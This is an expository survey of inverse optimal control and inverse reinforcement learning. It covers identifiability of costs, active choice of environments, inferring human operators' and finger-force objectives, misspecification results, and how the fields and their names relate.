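Even when the test succeeds, the estimate may be very sensitive to errors if the two environments are almost the same. Suppose the road in the second environment fails on 1% of attempts instead of being closed. The test still succeeds, but an error of 0.01 in the log-odds measured on the open road now shifts the estimate of r₁ − r₀ by about 0.7, compared with 0.007 when the road is completely closed. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the linear equations are to such errors. If the observer has only estimates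 of the transition probabilities, small errors in them can also change the rank. Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for that case.

Varying the plant can also fail to determine the part of the cost that matters. For the mass on the track, additional recordings with a heavier mass do not determine Q₁₂, but recordings of a controller that discounts future costs do. With R = 1, recordings of the undiscounted controller determine Q₁₁, and recordings of a controller with discount rate ρ determine Q₁₁ + ρQ₁₂. Dividing the difference by ρ gives Q₁₂.

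An observer cannot identify some rewards from behaviour, however many environments it sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. For example, a commuter may hate rain, but their choice of road doesn't affect the weather, so a penalty of 5 for each rainy day doesn't change their behaviour. The observer can predict which road the commuter will choose without knowing this penalty, but needs it to estimate how happy the commuter is.

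All of these results also assume that the reward stays the same while the environment or the discount factor changes. This is easy to arrange in a simulation. With people, comparing two discount factors usually means observing two individuals, who may well have different preferences too.

### Which environment to observe next

If demonstrations are hard to collect, the observer should choose environments that reveal the most about the cost. In the earlier example with two almost identical pairs of roads, the commuter's cost per kilometre, β, was 0.05. With 100 mornings for each pair, the standard error of β is about 0.37, too large for the estimate to be useful. If the roads in the second pair are instead equally long, the same number of mornings gives a standard error of about 0.04.

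Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice for soft-optimal experts. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows σ. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, because how much an environment reveals depends on the reward itself. For example, a choice between two roads reveals little if one is far better. The method then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that the data have so far constrained least. This is closely related to optimal experimental design in statistics.

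Villin and colleagues measure success by how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on the inferred reward, in the available environment where this loss is largest. After the warm-up, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. If the expert isn't soft-optimal in the assumed way, the guarantee includes an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short. For environments other than the available ones, it also includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

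## Inferring what human operators want

Choosing informative environments helps only if the observer knows how the agent turns its objective into behaviour. The programmer of a simulated controller knows this, but anyone who observes people has to assume it. A false assumption, which statisticians call misspecification, distorts the inferred objective, so a person who is slow or forgetful can appear to have strange preferences. Engineers encountered this problem within a year of Kalman's theorem, when they tried to work out what people minimize as they steer a machine.

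### Operators as regulators

Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, studied manual tracking for NASA. In a tracking task, a person watches an error on a display and moves a stick to bring it back to zero, much as a pilot keeps an aircraft on course. Engineers already suspected that skilled operators optimize something. In 1960, Leonard varied the parameters of models fitted to trained operators and found that the operators often came close to the smallest mean squared error their limitations allowed. The exception was the aileron control of a simulated F-80 jet, where the subjects steered loosely because they were concentrating on pitch. Obermayer and Muckler wanted to compute the criterion from the operator's behaviour instead of choosing it in advance, as Leonard had to.

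Obermayer and Muckler put other researchers' published linear models of operators into Kalman's equations and solved for the weights, without running new experiments. The models typically had a gain and one or two lags, sometimes a response to the error's rate of change, and often a pure delay for reaction time. The data were limited, generally to one person per condition.

They began by warning that a researcher who may choose any loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one. So they kept to Kalman's setting and added further assumptions. They set R = 1 and made Q diagonal, because a model with n state variables gives only enough equations to determine n weights. For the mass on a track, this makes Q₁₂ zero. They also left out the reaction delay because they considered it inadvertent and not part of the person's attempt to track well.

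### Weights that had to be positive

In the simplest task, the stick moves the marker on the display directly. The fitted model then has a steady gain g and a lag that dies out at a rate a. The calculation moves the person's lag into the plant, which gives

x' = −ax + u and u = −kx, with k = ga.

The Riccati equation for this plant gives q = k(k + 2a). In one condition that J. I. Elkind measured, g was about 2.1 and a was 3.65 per second, so k is 7.7 and q is about 116. Across all Elkind's conditions, q ranges from about 7 to 507.

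These weights all penalise error, which seems sensible, but they had to, because the formula gives a positive q for any positive k and a. The result also depends on leaving out the delay. With any delay, there is a frequency at which the person's correction arrives exactly out of step, and the model fails Kalman's test there. In the example, a delay of 0.2 seconds lowers the return difference to about 0.25 at 1.5 cycles per second, below the test's minimum of 1. No quadratic cost on the error and the stick alone, with non-negative weights, explains the model with its delay.

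When k, the product of the person's gain and bandwidth, is much larger than 2a, a constant q implies a constant k. Obermayer and Muckler found this encouraging because Elkind and a colleague had reported in 1959 that this product stays roughly constant when the target's motion changes. The figures in Obermayer and Muckler's own table don't support this well, since k varies from about 1.3 to 13.5 and is smaller than 2a in many conditions.

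The variation in q could have arisen without a change in the person's objective. Elkind's conditions differed in how fast the target moved, but the regulator calculation leaves out the target's motion and models the person as correcting an error once and then waiting. A person with a fixed objective may well respond differently to a slow, predictable target than to a fast one, and this difference would appear in the calculation as a change in preferences.

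### Weights that had to be negative

Models of higher order gave stranger results. For the mass on a track with a diagonal Q, the law u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ leads to

Q₁₁ = k₁² and Q₂₂ = k₂² − 2k₁.

If the fitted model has no response to velocity, k₂ is zero and Q₂₂ must be −2k₁. The person then seems to enjoy speed, but only because the model has no velocity term.

Something very similar happened with eight models that Adams and Bergeron had fitted to people whose stick controlled the marker's speed. Each model has two lags with the same rate a, which the calculation again moves into the plant. With x for the marker's position, the plant and the law are

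x''' + 2ax'' + a²x' = u and u = −k(cx + x'),

where c is a constant in the fitted model. Solving for a diagonal Q gives a weight of k²c² on position, k² + 2ka² − 4ack on velocity and −2k on acceleration. These formulas reproduce Obermayer and Muckler's computed weights. Four of the eight cases are:

| Gain k | Weight on position | Weight on velocity | Weight on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.2 | 5,346 | 1,037 | −64.4 |
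| 14.0 | 64 | 245 | −28.0 |
| 8.6 | 165 | 77 | −17.2 |
| 5.9 | 257 | −31 | −11.9 |

The last weight is −2 times the gain in all eight cases. It is negative because the model does not respond to acceleration. Allowing products of state variables in the cost would not have helped, because a model of this form always fails Kalman's test at high frequencies. The negative weights are therefore no more informative about the operators than the positive ones in the simpler task.

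The problem goes away if the model also includes a weak response to acceleration. If the gain of this response is h, the weight on acceleration becomes h² + 4ah − 2k. For the model in the first row, where a is 4.54, the weight reaches zero at h = 3.04, which is small compared with the gains of 73 on position and 32 on velocity. Obermayer and Muckler similarly added a response to one more state variable in another of their models and strengthened it until all the weights were acceptable. A moderate response was enough.

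They suggested that people may respond to these higher derivatives, but too weakly for the original measurements to detect. Alternatively, a person who can't see a derivative might estimate it from past errors. Some of the lag in the fitted model would then come from that estimation, and it was a mistake to attribute all of it to the plant. They also noted that someone who minimizes the absolute error instead of its square could appear not to optimize at all. They called their data inconclusive, and none of their explanations involves operators liking error.

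Their strongest complaint was that the instructions in experiments usually implied "some vague minimization of error", while a complete objective also needs weights on control effort and on the derivatives of the error. Without instructions that specified these weights, each subject could choose a different trade-off, and researchers would be pooling data from different tasks. Experimenters could study the missing variables by using displays that showed people more than the current error. Muckler and Obermayer (1967), in *Manual control system performance with quickened display*, later studied tracking with such displays, including one that showed state variables.

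### Pressing with several fingers

Later researchers avoided some of these difficulties by studying tasks without dynamics. When a person presses on a surface with four fingers, many combinations of finger forces can produce a given total force, and the combination they choose may reveal a cost function. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky (2011), in *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems*, complain that researchers usually guessed a cost function from intuition and checked that it fitted, but didn't ask whether others would fit just as well.

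Different costs can often explain the same finger forces. Suppose each finger always supplies a fixed share aᵢ of the total force, however large the total is. Then minimizing the sum of Fᵢ²/aᵢ predicts the forces Fᵢ perfectly, but so does minimizing the sum of Fᵢ³/aᵢ². Repeating the experiment with more total forces can't distinguish these two costs.

Varying a second requirement can distinguish between cost functions that predict the same forces under the first. If three fingers must press with a total force of 30 newtons, minimizing the sum of the squared forces and minimizing the sum of the cubed forces both give 10 newtons per finger. If the first finger must also press 12 newtons harder than the third, as if to keep a tray from tipping, minimizing squares gives forces of 16, 10 and 4 newtons, while minimizing cubes gives about 15.4, 11.2 and 3.4.

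Terekhov and Zatsiorsky build on a uniqueness theorem that they proved with colleagues in 2010. It applies to additive costs, which are sums of one function per finger, and to linear requirements Cx = b, where x lists the forces. The experimenter must vary at least two requirements independently, and the optimal forces must form a surface with as many dimensions as there are requirements. The requirements also must not split the fingers into groups that could be optimized separately. For example, if one requirement fixes the total force of three fingers and another fixes the total of the first and third, together they determine the second finger's force, so measuring that force gives no information about the finger's cost.

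Under these conditions, any two additive costs that fit are the same up to scale, a constant and a term of the form qᵀCx. This last term always equals qᵀb, so no choice of forces can change it. It is the static counterpart of the boundary terms in the regulator problem, and experiments with a different matrix C can determine it. The theorem applies only within the range of forces observed for each finger.

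Terekhov and Zatsiorsky used data simulated from a known cost to test what happens when the conditions fail. With a single requirement, one fitting method returned a smooth, plausible, but wrong cost. Another method, which solves the optimality conditions directly, stopped with an error because its equations had no unique solution. They recommend the second method, partly because it gives an error when the data clearly violate the conditions. It was also over 300 times faster.

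The theorem removes much of the ambiguity for a person who minimizes an additive cost exactly, but it can't establish that the person does so. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky accept that researchers can never guarantee additivity in practice. They argue that if an additive cost fits rich data, any non-additive alternative would have to be rather contrived. This argument about the cost's form is reasonable, but it leaves open whether people minimize a cost at all.

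### Separating the objective from the planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about rationality. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

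If the planner is unrestricted, every reward fits every policy, because for any reward some planner would produce the observed policy. The agent that goes to the kitchen and stays there may like the kitchen and plan well, may dislike the kitchen and always choose the worst action by its own standards, or may follow a fixed routine and want something else. Whatever policy a machine chooses when acting for this agent, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the agent's behaviour.

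An agent that maximizes a reward behaves identically in every environment to one that minimizes the negative of that reward. We therefore can't tell the two apart by collecting data from more environments, although such data helped with optimal and soft-optimal agents.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Suppose there is a sensible pair, in which the planner has realistic biases and the reward reflects plausible wants. A program can generate this pair, compute its policy, and then output a planner that always produces that policy, together with a reward of zero. The extra steps take only a few lines, so this useless pair is never much more complex than the sensible one. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward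 is also a short operation, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

They also argue that sensible pairs are considerably more complex than useless ones, because they must include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the pairs were equally simple, the observer would have no reason to choose the sensible one.

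### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Most IRL methods assume a specific planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They consider an analyst who has unlimited data from a person following one behavioural model, but who infers the reward using another. The analyst's model is robust to the difference if the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

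The assumption of strict optimality is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model is more robust. It differs from the soft-optimal model only in that the agent values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. An analyst who uses it recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To also recover the right ranking of all policies, the analyst needs the person to follow the Boltzmann model exactly, except that the amount of noise may differ. The maximum-entropy model has the same limitation for rankings.

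The result for the Boltzmann model adds little to what the data already provide. If people take the best action most often, an analyst can find the optimal policy by noting the most frequent action in each state, without inferring a reward. An inferred reward is useful mainly for predicting behaviour in new conditions, and those predictions can be wrong even when the model is correctly specified, as in the closed-road example.

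The analyst must also know how the person discounts the future. Suppose someone can take a reward of 10 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 40. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 13.9 now, so this person tends to wait. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer from the same choice frequencies that the later reward is 15.4. If a machine then combines that estimate with the person's actual discount factor, it values the later reward at 5.4 now and takes the 10 immediately, even though the person prefers to wait.

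Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models all have this weakness for discount factors, except where actions don't affect what happens next. They also prove a similar weakness for wrong beliefs about the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the conclusion to a wide class of behavioural models. The proofs allow any reward function, so the problem can disappear if the analyst has good reason to restrict the rewards. For example, if only one transition can have a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

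The 2022 paper asked whether the optimal policies match exactly, so it left open whether small errors in the model have small effects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose lapses of attention lead a driver to take the wrong road on one morning in a thousand, however bad that road is. A soft-optimal model with σ = 1 then infers an advantage of about 6.9 for the right road. It infers the same advantage whether taking the wrong road lowers the driver's reward by 20 units or, because the road leads over a cliff, by 1,000.

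The guarantee by Villin and colleagues bounds the loss from acting on the inferred reward, not the error in the reward itself. It seems more optimistic because the extra loss grows only in proportion to the expert's departure from the assumed model. An analyst who badly underestimates the penalty for the cliff can still choose the right road, but the mistake becomes serious when the analyst has to weigh the cliff against something new, such as the price of a guardrail.

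### Modest assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and how irrational they are, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer what people want.

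Some of the useless explanations are easy to exclude with assumptions that few would dispute for most everyday behaviour. Assuming that people do better than chance by their own standards rules out that they are trying to get the opposite of what they want, and assuming that their choices would change with their wants rules out that they are following a fixed routine. However, these assumptions don't determine how strong a bias is, and the size of a bias can change the inferred objective as much as whether the bias exists.

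A false belief has this effect even in the scalar regulator. On the plant x' = x + u, a gain of 1.5 implied q = −0.75, which rewards error. But if the person believes the plant is x' = 0.5x + u and controls it optimally on that basis, the formula q = k(k − 2a) with a = 0.5 gives q = 0.75. The same gain then fits a person who penalizes error but underestimates how fast the plant diverges. Any believed value of a below 0.75 gives a positive q, so the gain alone can't determine both the belief and the cost.

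In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) assume that an animal or person acts optimally according to an internal model that may be wrong, and they estimate the model and the preferences together. They test the method on a virtual task in which an agent steers towards a briefly visible "firefly" and has to remember where it was. The method recovered the parameters of simulated agents within the limits set by the data. They acknowledge that the joint problem generally has no unique solution and becomes solvable only if the analyst restricts the internal model enough. A good fit to real data would not prove that the animal's policy belongs to the assumed class.

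*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) generalizes the approach by letting the analyst choose which factors to impose as a standard and which to learn from behaviour. The learned factors can include biased beliefs and limits on how complex a person's decisions are. Someone studying doctors might take the patient's health as the objective and ask how the doctors' decisions depart from it. The analyst then doesn't have to infer the objective, but if the doctors also care about something else, such as cost, the method will treat that concern as a bias.

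Evidence from outside the task can reduce the need for such choices. *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination* told people to minimize the squared error between the force they produced and a required force, and showed them the resulting score, much as Obermayer and Muckler had wanted. It also measured the noise in each finger's force, which grows in proportion to the force. Someone who cares only about accuracy should divide the force in inverse proportion to the square of each finger's relative variability, so a finger with twice the relative variability should supply a quarter as much force. Minimizing the sum of squared commands would instead divide the force equally. Because the noise was measured separately, researchers can compare people's choices with a prediction for pure accuracy instead of adjusting the noise until the choices fit. The candidate costs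 still included effort, since people told to be accurate may also care about effort.

Asking people what they want also helps, but an answer is another piece of behaviour that needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. Anyone who relies on such statements has to assume that they are mostly accurate and decide which ones to trust when they conflict.

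Modest assumptions can therefore be enough to infer what people want in a narrow task such as finger pressing, where researchers can measure people's physical limits and check predictions against new trials. For broad preferences, such as how someone weighs health against pleasure, researchers have no comparable way to measure how far the person's choices fall short of their own aims. The assumptions may still be correct, but the inferred preferences depend more on them, and they are harder to check.

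### Checking the model and varying the task

An analyst can test some assumptions about behaviour before computing any cost. *Optimality vs. variability* describes a four-finger task in which people produced many combinations of total force and turning moment. If people minimize an additive quadratic cost, their finger forces should lie on a plane, apart from noise. Two directions of variation accounted for over 90% of the variance, so the data passed this check, and the researchers then computed a cost. A fixed habit could also produce a plane, but an additive quadratic cost would usually fit that plane imperfectly, because a plane in the space of four finger forces can tilt in four independent ways and the cost's weights can account for only three. An analyst can therefore use the misfit as a further test.

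Forbidding negative weights can hide a failed model. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* fitted a mixture of candidate costs to people's reaching movements. For the most typical subject, the weights for torque and effort were zero, the lowest value the algorithm allowed. A zero weight may mean that the subject ignores the quantity or that a negative weight would have fitted better. Obermayer and Muckler's calculation had no such limit, so its negative weights at least showed that something was wrong. The size of a weight can also mislead. In the reaching study, a term for the path's length in a certain geometry had a noticeable weight but generally contributed less than 1% of the total cost, while energy contributed 58% on average.

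More flexible objectives make it harder to detect a wrong model. In *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) let the weights on candidate costs change during a standing long jump. People plausibly care about different things at take-off and landing. But if the list of candidate costs is incomplete, changing weights can also compensate for the missing costs, and the analyst would then report a change of objective that didn't happen.

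When several models of the person fit the data, an honest report includes the costs that each implies. Suppose the measurements for the first tracking model can't rule out a response to acceleration with a gain anywhere from 0 to 6. With the other gains fixed, the weight on position is always 5,346, but the weight on velocity could be anywhere from 160 to 1,037 and the weight on acceleration anywhere from −64 to 81. The data therefore constrain the weight on position but put almost no constraint on the weight on acceleration, an uncertainty that Obermayer and Muckler's single value of −64.4 hides.

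To narrow the range, the analyst must change the task so that the remaining explanations imply different behaviour. Take again the person with a gain of 1.5 on the plant x' = x + u, who either has a taste for error or believes that the plant runs away half as fast as it does. Suppose the person now practises on x' = 2x + u. With the same taste for error and a correct belief, the best gain is about 3.8. If the person again underestimates the plant by half, the gain will be about 2.3, which is just enough to keep the state under control. If the belief hasn't changed, the gain will stay at 1.5 and the error will grow. The analyst still needs an assumption about how beliefs adapt to a new plant, but could help to check it by asking the person to predict how the plant will move with the stick released.

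## Where the settings differ, and what machine learning took over

Much of Obermayer and Muckler's trouble came from applying a theorem about complete control laws to a few noisy measurements of people. Comparing results across fields carries a similar risk. The table compares classical work on inverse optimal control, from the 1960s and 1970s, with typical work on IRL.

| | Classical inverse optimal control | Inverse reinforcement learning |
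|---|---|---|
| What the analyst observes | Usually a complete control law | Usually a finite number of trajectories |
| Dynamics | Known, mostly linear | Known in early work, often unknown since |
| Objective | Quadratic, or another simple form | Any reward, or a weighted sum of features |
| Behaviour | Deterministic and strictly optimal | Often random and soft-optimal |
| The future | Counts in full, and the law must be stable | Counts less the further away it is |
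| Usual purpose | To design or certify a controller | To imitate, predict or explain an agent |

### Data, dynamics and behaviour

The use of demonstrations separates the two fields less sharply than Adams and colleagues suggest. They consider it the most striking difference, and say that control theorists started from a function the designer had chosen. In their account, the fields became interchangeable after 2012, when Aghasadeghi and colleagues applied the control-theoretic ideas to observed trajectories. But Obermayer and Muckler computed costs from measured human behaviour in 1965, and two of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* need the agent's complete policy. The main identification theorems in both fields also assume a complete policy, so we can compare them directly. Kalman's theorem doesn't cover how many trajectories are enough.

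Whether the dynamics are known doesn't separate the two fields well either. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) says that IRL, unlike inverse optimal control, doesn't assume access to the dynamics. But Russell's 1998 definition of IRL included a model of the environment, and all three of Ng and Russell's algorithms need the transition probabilities. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning: Challenges, methods and progress* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) also lists fully known transition probabilities among the inputs to classical IRL. Control theorists have since dropped the assumption as well, for example in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025).

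The class of objectives matters more. Quadratic costs are a small part of all possible costs, so any ambiguity among them remains when the analyst allows other costs, but uniqueness may not. On the plant x' = u with r = 1, a gain of 2 determines q only because the analyst has ruled out every cost that isn't quadratic.

Discounting changes which control laws are optimal. Kalman considered only stable laws and gave the distant future full weight. If a controller instead discounts costs at a rate ρ, the formula for the scalar plant x' = ax + u with r = 1 becomes

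q = k(k − 2a + ρ).

For a = 1, no undiscounted cost with a non-negative q makes a gain of 1.5 optimal, but with ρ = 1 this gain is optimal for q = 0.75. With ρ = 2 and q = 0.25, the best gain is 0.5 and the state grows forever, because the discount shrinks future costs faster than the growing state increases them. An optimal policy for a discounted reward therefore need not be stable, and Kalman's test doesn't apply to it. Impatience can also be mistaken for a false belief, because in this formula a discount rate of 1 has the same effect as believing that the plant is x' = 0.5x + u.

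The gap between deterministic and random behaviour is narrower than it looks. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, describe a model in which each state has passive dynamics, the probabilities p(x'|x) of the next state if the agent does nothing. The agent can replace them with other probabilities π(x'|x). It pays a cost q(x) for the current state plus the relative entropy between π and p, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. If V is the least cost still to come, the best choice makes π(x'|x) proportional to

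p(x'|x) exp(−V(x')).

This is soft-optimal behaviour, since next states with a lower remaining cost become exponentially more likely.

The same model contains a version of the regulator's cost. Suppose noise of variance σ² per unit of time enters a plant through the same channel as the control u. Over a short time h, the control shifts the average next state by hu, while the noise has variance hσ². The relative entropy between the shifted and unshifted normal distributions is (hu)²/(2hσ²) = hu²/(2σ²). Per unit of time, the penalty for departing from the passive dynamics is therefore Ru², with R = 1/(2σ²).

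Dvijotham and Todorov used this model to identify the control problem that maximum-entropy IRL inverts. Ziebart and colleagues had specified a distribution over trajectories in 2008 but no forward problem. Dvijotham and Todorov showed that the forward problem is the one in this model, with passive dynamics that make all possible next states equally likely. That assumption is awkward for physical systems, because the next position of a ball in the air, for example, isn't random.

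According to Dvijotham and Todorov, the policy in their model determines the cost uniquely. The mass on a track is an exception if the control affects its next speed but not its next position, because any function of position can still serve as a potential. Uniqueness therefore requires a condition such as the agent being able to influence every part of the state within one step.

### What a fitting cost is for

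Kalman and his successors were mainly interested in good controllers. Engineers never have an exact model of the system they want to control, so it is useful to know how wrong the model can be before the controlled system becomes unstable. One measure of this is the gain margin, the range of factors by which the strength of the control can be multiplied while the system stays stable. Another is the phase margin, the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the system can tolerate at a frequency where a signal comes back around the feedback loop with its original amplitude.

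Both margins follow from Kalman's condition. With L(ω) = K(iωI − A)⁻¹B, the return difference is F(ω) = 1 + L(ω). The system is on the edge of instability when L(ω) = −1, because the returning signal then exactly sustains itself. Kalman's condition, |1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1, means that L(ω) is always at least 1 away from −1.

If the control becomes c times as strong, cL can equal −1 only if L equals −1/c. But L can't take any value between −2 and 0, and −1/c lies in that range for every c above ½. The control can therefore become arbitrarily strong, or lose almost half its strength, without making the system unstable.

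A lag rotates L around zero without changing its size, so it can bring L to −1 only from a point of size 1. A point of size 1 at an angle φ from −1 is a distance 2 sin(φ/2) from it, which is at least 1 only if φ is at least 60°. The system therefore tolerates any lag of less than 60°, a sixth of a cycle.

For the plant x' = x + u with a gain of 3, the phase margin is about 70°, which corresponds to a delay of 0.44 time units. A gain of 1.5, which fails Kalman's test, gives only 48°. A gain of 100 gives 89°, but a delay of only 0.016 time units uses up that margin because the critical frequency is much higher. The guarantee therefore sets a minimum phase margin but not a minimum tolerable delay. It also assumes that the controller has access to the whole state. John Doyle showed in 1978 that the margins can become arbitrarily small when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

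When several costs fit, a designer can use any of them for a certificate of this kind, as long as it belongs to Kalman's class. All the values of Q₁₂ that explain the mass on the track give the same F(ω), and therefore the same margins. The restriction to Kalman's class is essential because the cost |u + Kx|², which is outside it, fits every linear law, including unstable ones, and so guarantees nothing.

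Dvijotham and Todorov recount how control theorists later turned the certificate into a design method. The designer picks a control-Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that some control can always make smaller, and treats it as the cost still to come. The designer then derives the control law from it and works out the running cost last. For the plant x' = x + u with r = 1, choosing 3x² gives the law u = −3x and then q = 3. The method needs no data, but finding a suitable function takes guesswork.

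A machine can also use the certificate when it learns from demonstrations. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* requires the learned policy to be optimal for some LQR cost. Suppose that fitting a few noisy demonstrations on the plant x' = x + u gives a gain of 0.9. With this gain, the state would grow without bound. The constraint rules it out by allowing only gains of 2 or more, even when the demonstrator's cost is unknown.

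Imitating an expert requires even less. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then wᵀμ, where μ lists the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. A policy with the same μ as the expert's has the same value, whatever w is. If the two μ vectors differ by a vector of length ε and w has length at most 1, the learner's value is at most ε below the expert's. Abbeel and Ng therefore guarantee performance close to the expert's, but note that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

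An imitator may not need a reward. Adams and colleagues report that Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared IRL with copying the policy directly in 2013. When the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed the same, inferring the reward only added error. IRL did better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed. A reward is also useful when the imitator's robot already has a planner. Crusher, an off-road vehicle that crossed thousands of kilometres of rough terrain, planned its routes using a cost for each patch of ground, and engineers found it hard to set these costs by hand from camera images and maps. Learning the costs from human demonstrations solved that problem, and the learned costs only had to lead to good routes.

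Accounts differ on how much the learned reward contributed to the best-known application of IRL. According to Arora and Doshi, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Dvijotham and Todorov write that Pieter Abbeel's team tried this for aerobatic flight, gave up, and recorded reference trajectories from human pilots instead. In either case, the researchers judged success by how the helicopter flew.

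Ambiguity is a problem when the goal is to explain behaviour, as with the pilot's two separate tasks, or to predict it in new conditions, as with the closed road.

*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that the best reward to act on can be one that doesn't fit the evidence. Suppose the evidence about a dinner guest fits two rewards. In one, curry is worth 10 to the guest, soup 0 and bread 8. In the other, curry is worth 0, soup 10 and bread 8. A host who acts on either one risks serving a dish worth 0. A host who acts on their average (5, 5 and 8) serves bread, which is worth only 2 less than the guest's favorite in either case. But the average doesn't fit the evidence, so someone who wants to know what the guest likes should report both rewards instead.

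### What the founding papers cited

Russell proposed IRL in a three-page paper that cites two works by economists, Thomas Sargent's 1978 study estimating firms' demand for labour and John Rust's 1994 paper on whether people follow Bellman's principle of optimality. It also cites work on control, including Karl Åström's 1965 paper on Markov decision processes with incomplete information, and studies of horses' gaits and foraging bees. It does not cite Kalman's 1964 paper or Bellman and Kalaba's memorandum. Russell's paper therefore directed machine learning researchers to econometrics from the start, but not to the control theorists who had posed the inverse problem.

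Two years later, Ng and Russell's abstract presented the large set of rewards for which one policy is optimal as a key issue. It mentions no earlier field, though abstracts rarely do. Control theorists had already studied the problem. Kalman asked in 1964 for every performance index that a given control law optimizes, and by 1973 Jameson and Kreindler had a construction with a free matrix. Some later authors date the discovery too late. Arora and Doshi write that Ng and Russell were the first to notice the problem, while Cao and colleagues credit Russell's 1998 paper. Ng and Russell contributed a description of the whole set for an MDP and proposed algorithms for choosing from it.

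Machine-learning papers have since cited Kalman's paper regularly, from Dvijotham and Todorov's in 2010 to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) cites the 1994 book by Boyd and colleagues that treats the inverse LQR problem, and Cao and colleagues cite both works. A citation shows that researchers knew of a work, but not that they used its results. Dvijotham and Todorov did use an idea from control. Like designers who start from a control-Lyapunov function, they estimate the value function first and then compute the cost from it with an explicit formula.

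### The dispute over the name

Andrew Bagnell, who helped develop maximum-margin planning, defends the older name, "inverse optimal control", in *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of a draft textbook. He argues that "inverse reinforcement learning" is somewhat misleading because the plant is unknown in reinforcement learning, whereas researchers who infer a reward from demonstrations typically assume a known plant and an unknown reward. They are therefore inverting optimal control. He adds that the older name is more widely used and keeps the connection to the literature that began with Kalman.

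The argument described the early algorithms well, since they all needed the transition probabilities, but it is weaker now that many methods work without them. It also depends on what "reinforcement learning" means. Arora and Doshi point out that people use the term both for a problem and for a class of methods. If the term means the problem of finding behaviour that earns the most reward, then IRL is the inverse of that problem, whether or not the plant is known.

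Others disagree about how the two names relate. *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020) treats IRL as the modern branch of inverse optimal control. An encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists the two as synonyms. Arora and Doshi define inverse optimal control as learning a map from states to actions, which need not involve recovering a reward. That definition excludes Kalman's problem, where the map is given and the cost is unknown.

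Operations researchers have another name for the problem, the "inverse Markov decision process". In 2010 Zeynep Erkin and colleagues used one to infer patients' preferences from their decisions about when to accept a liver from a living donor. A reader who searches for only one of these names will miss much of the relevant work.

### The same theorem or a similar difficulty

When people say that control theory or econometrics "anticipated" a result in machine learning, they may mean that the earlier field proved the same theorem, or only that it faced a similar difficulty.

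| Earlier work | Later work in machine learning | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman's optimality test (1964) | Kalman constraint on a learned policy (2020) | Same condition, taken over with credit |
| Magnac and Thesmar on identification (2002) | Cao and colleagues on identification (2021) | Same theorem for the soft-optimal model |
| Hotz and Miller's inversion of choice probabilities (1993) | Classifier in adversarial IRL (2017) | Same information, obtained differently |
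| Free matrix in the regulator's cost (1973) | Potential shaping (1999) | Same cancellation, different theorems |
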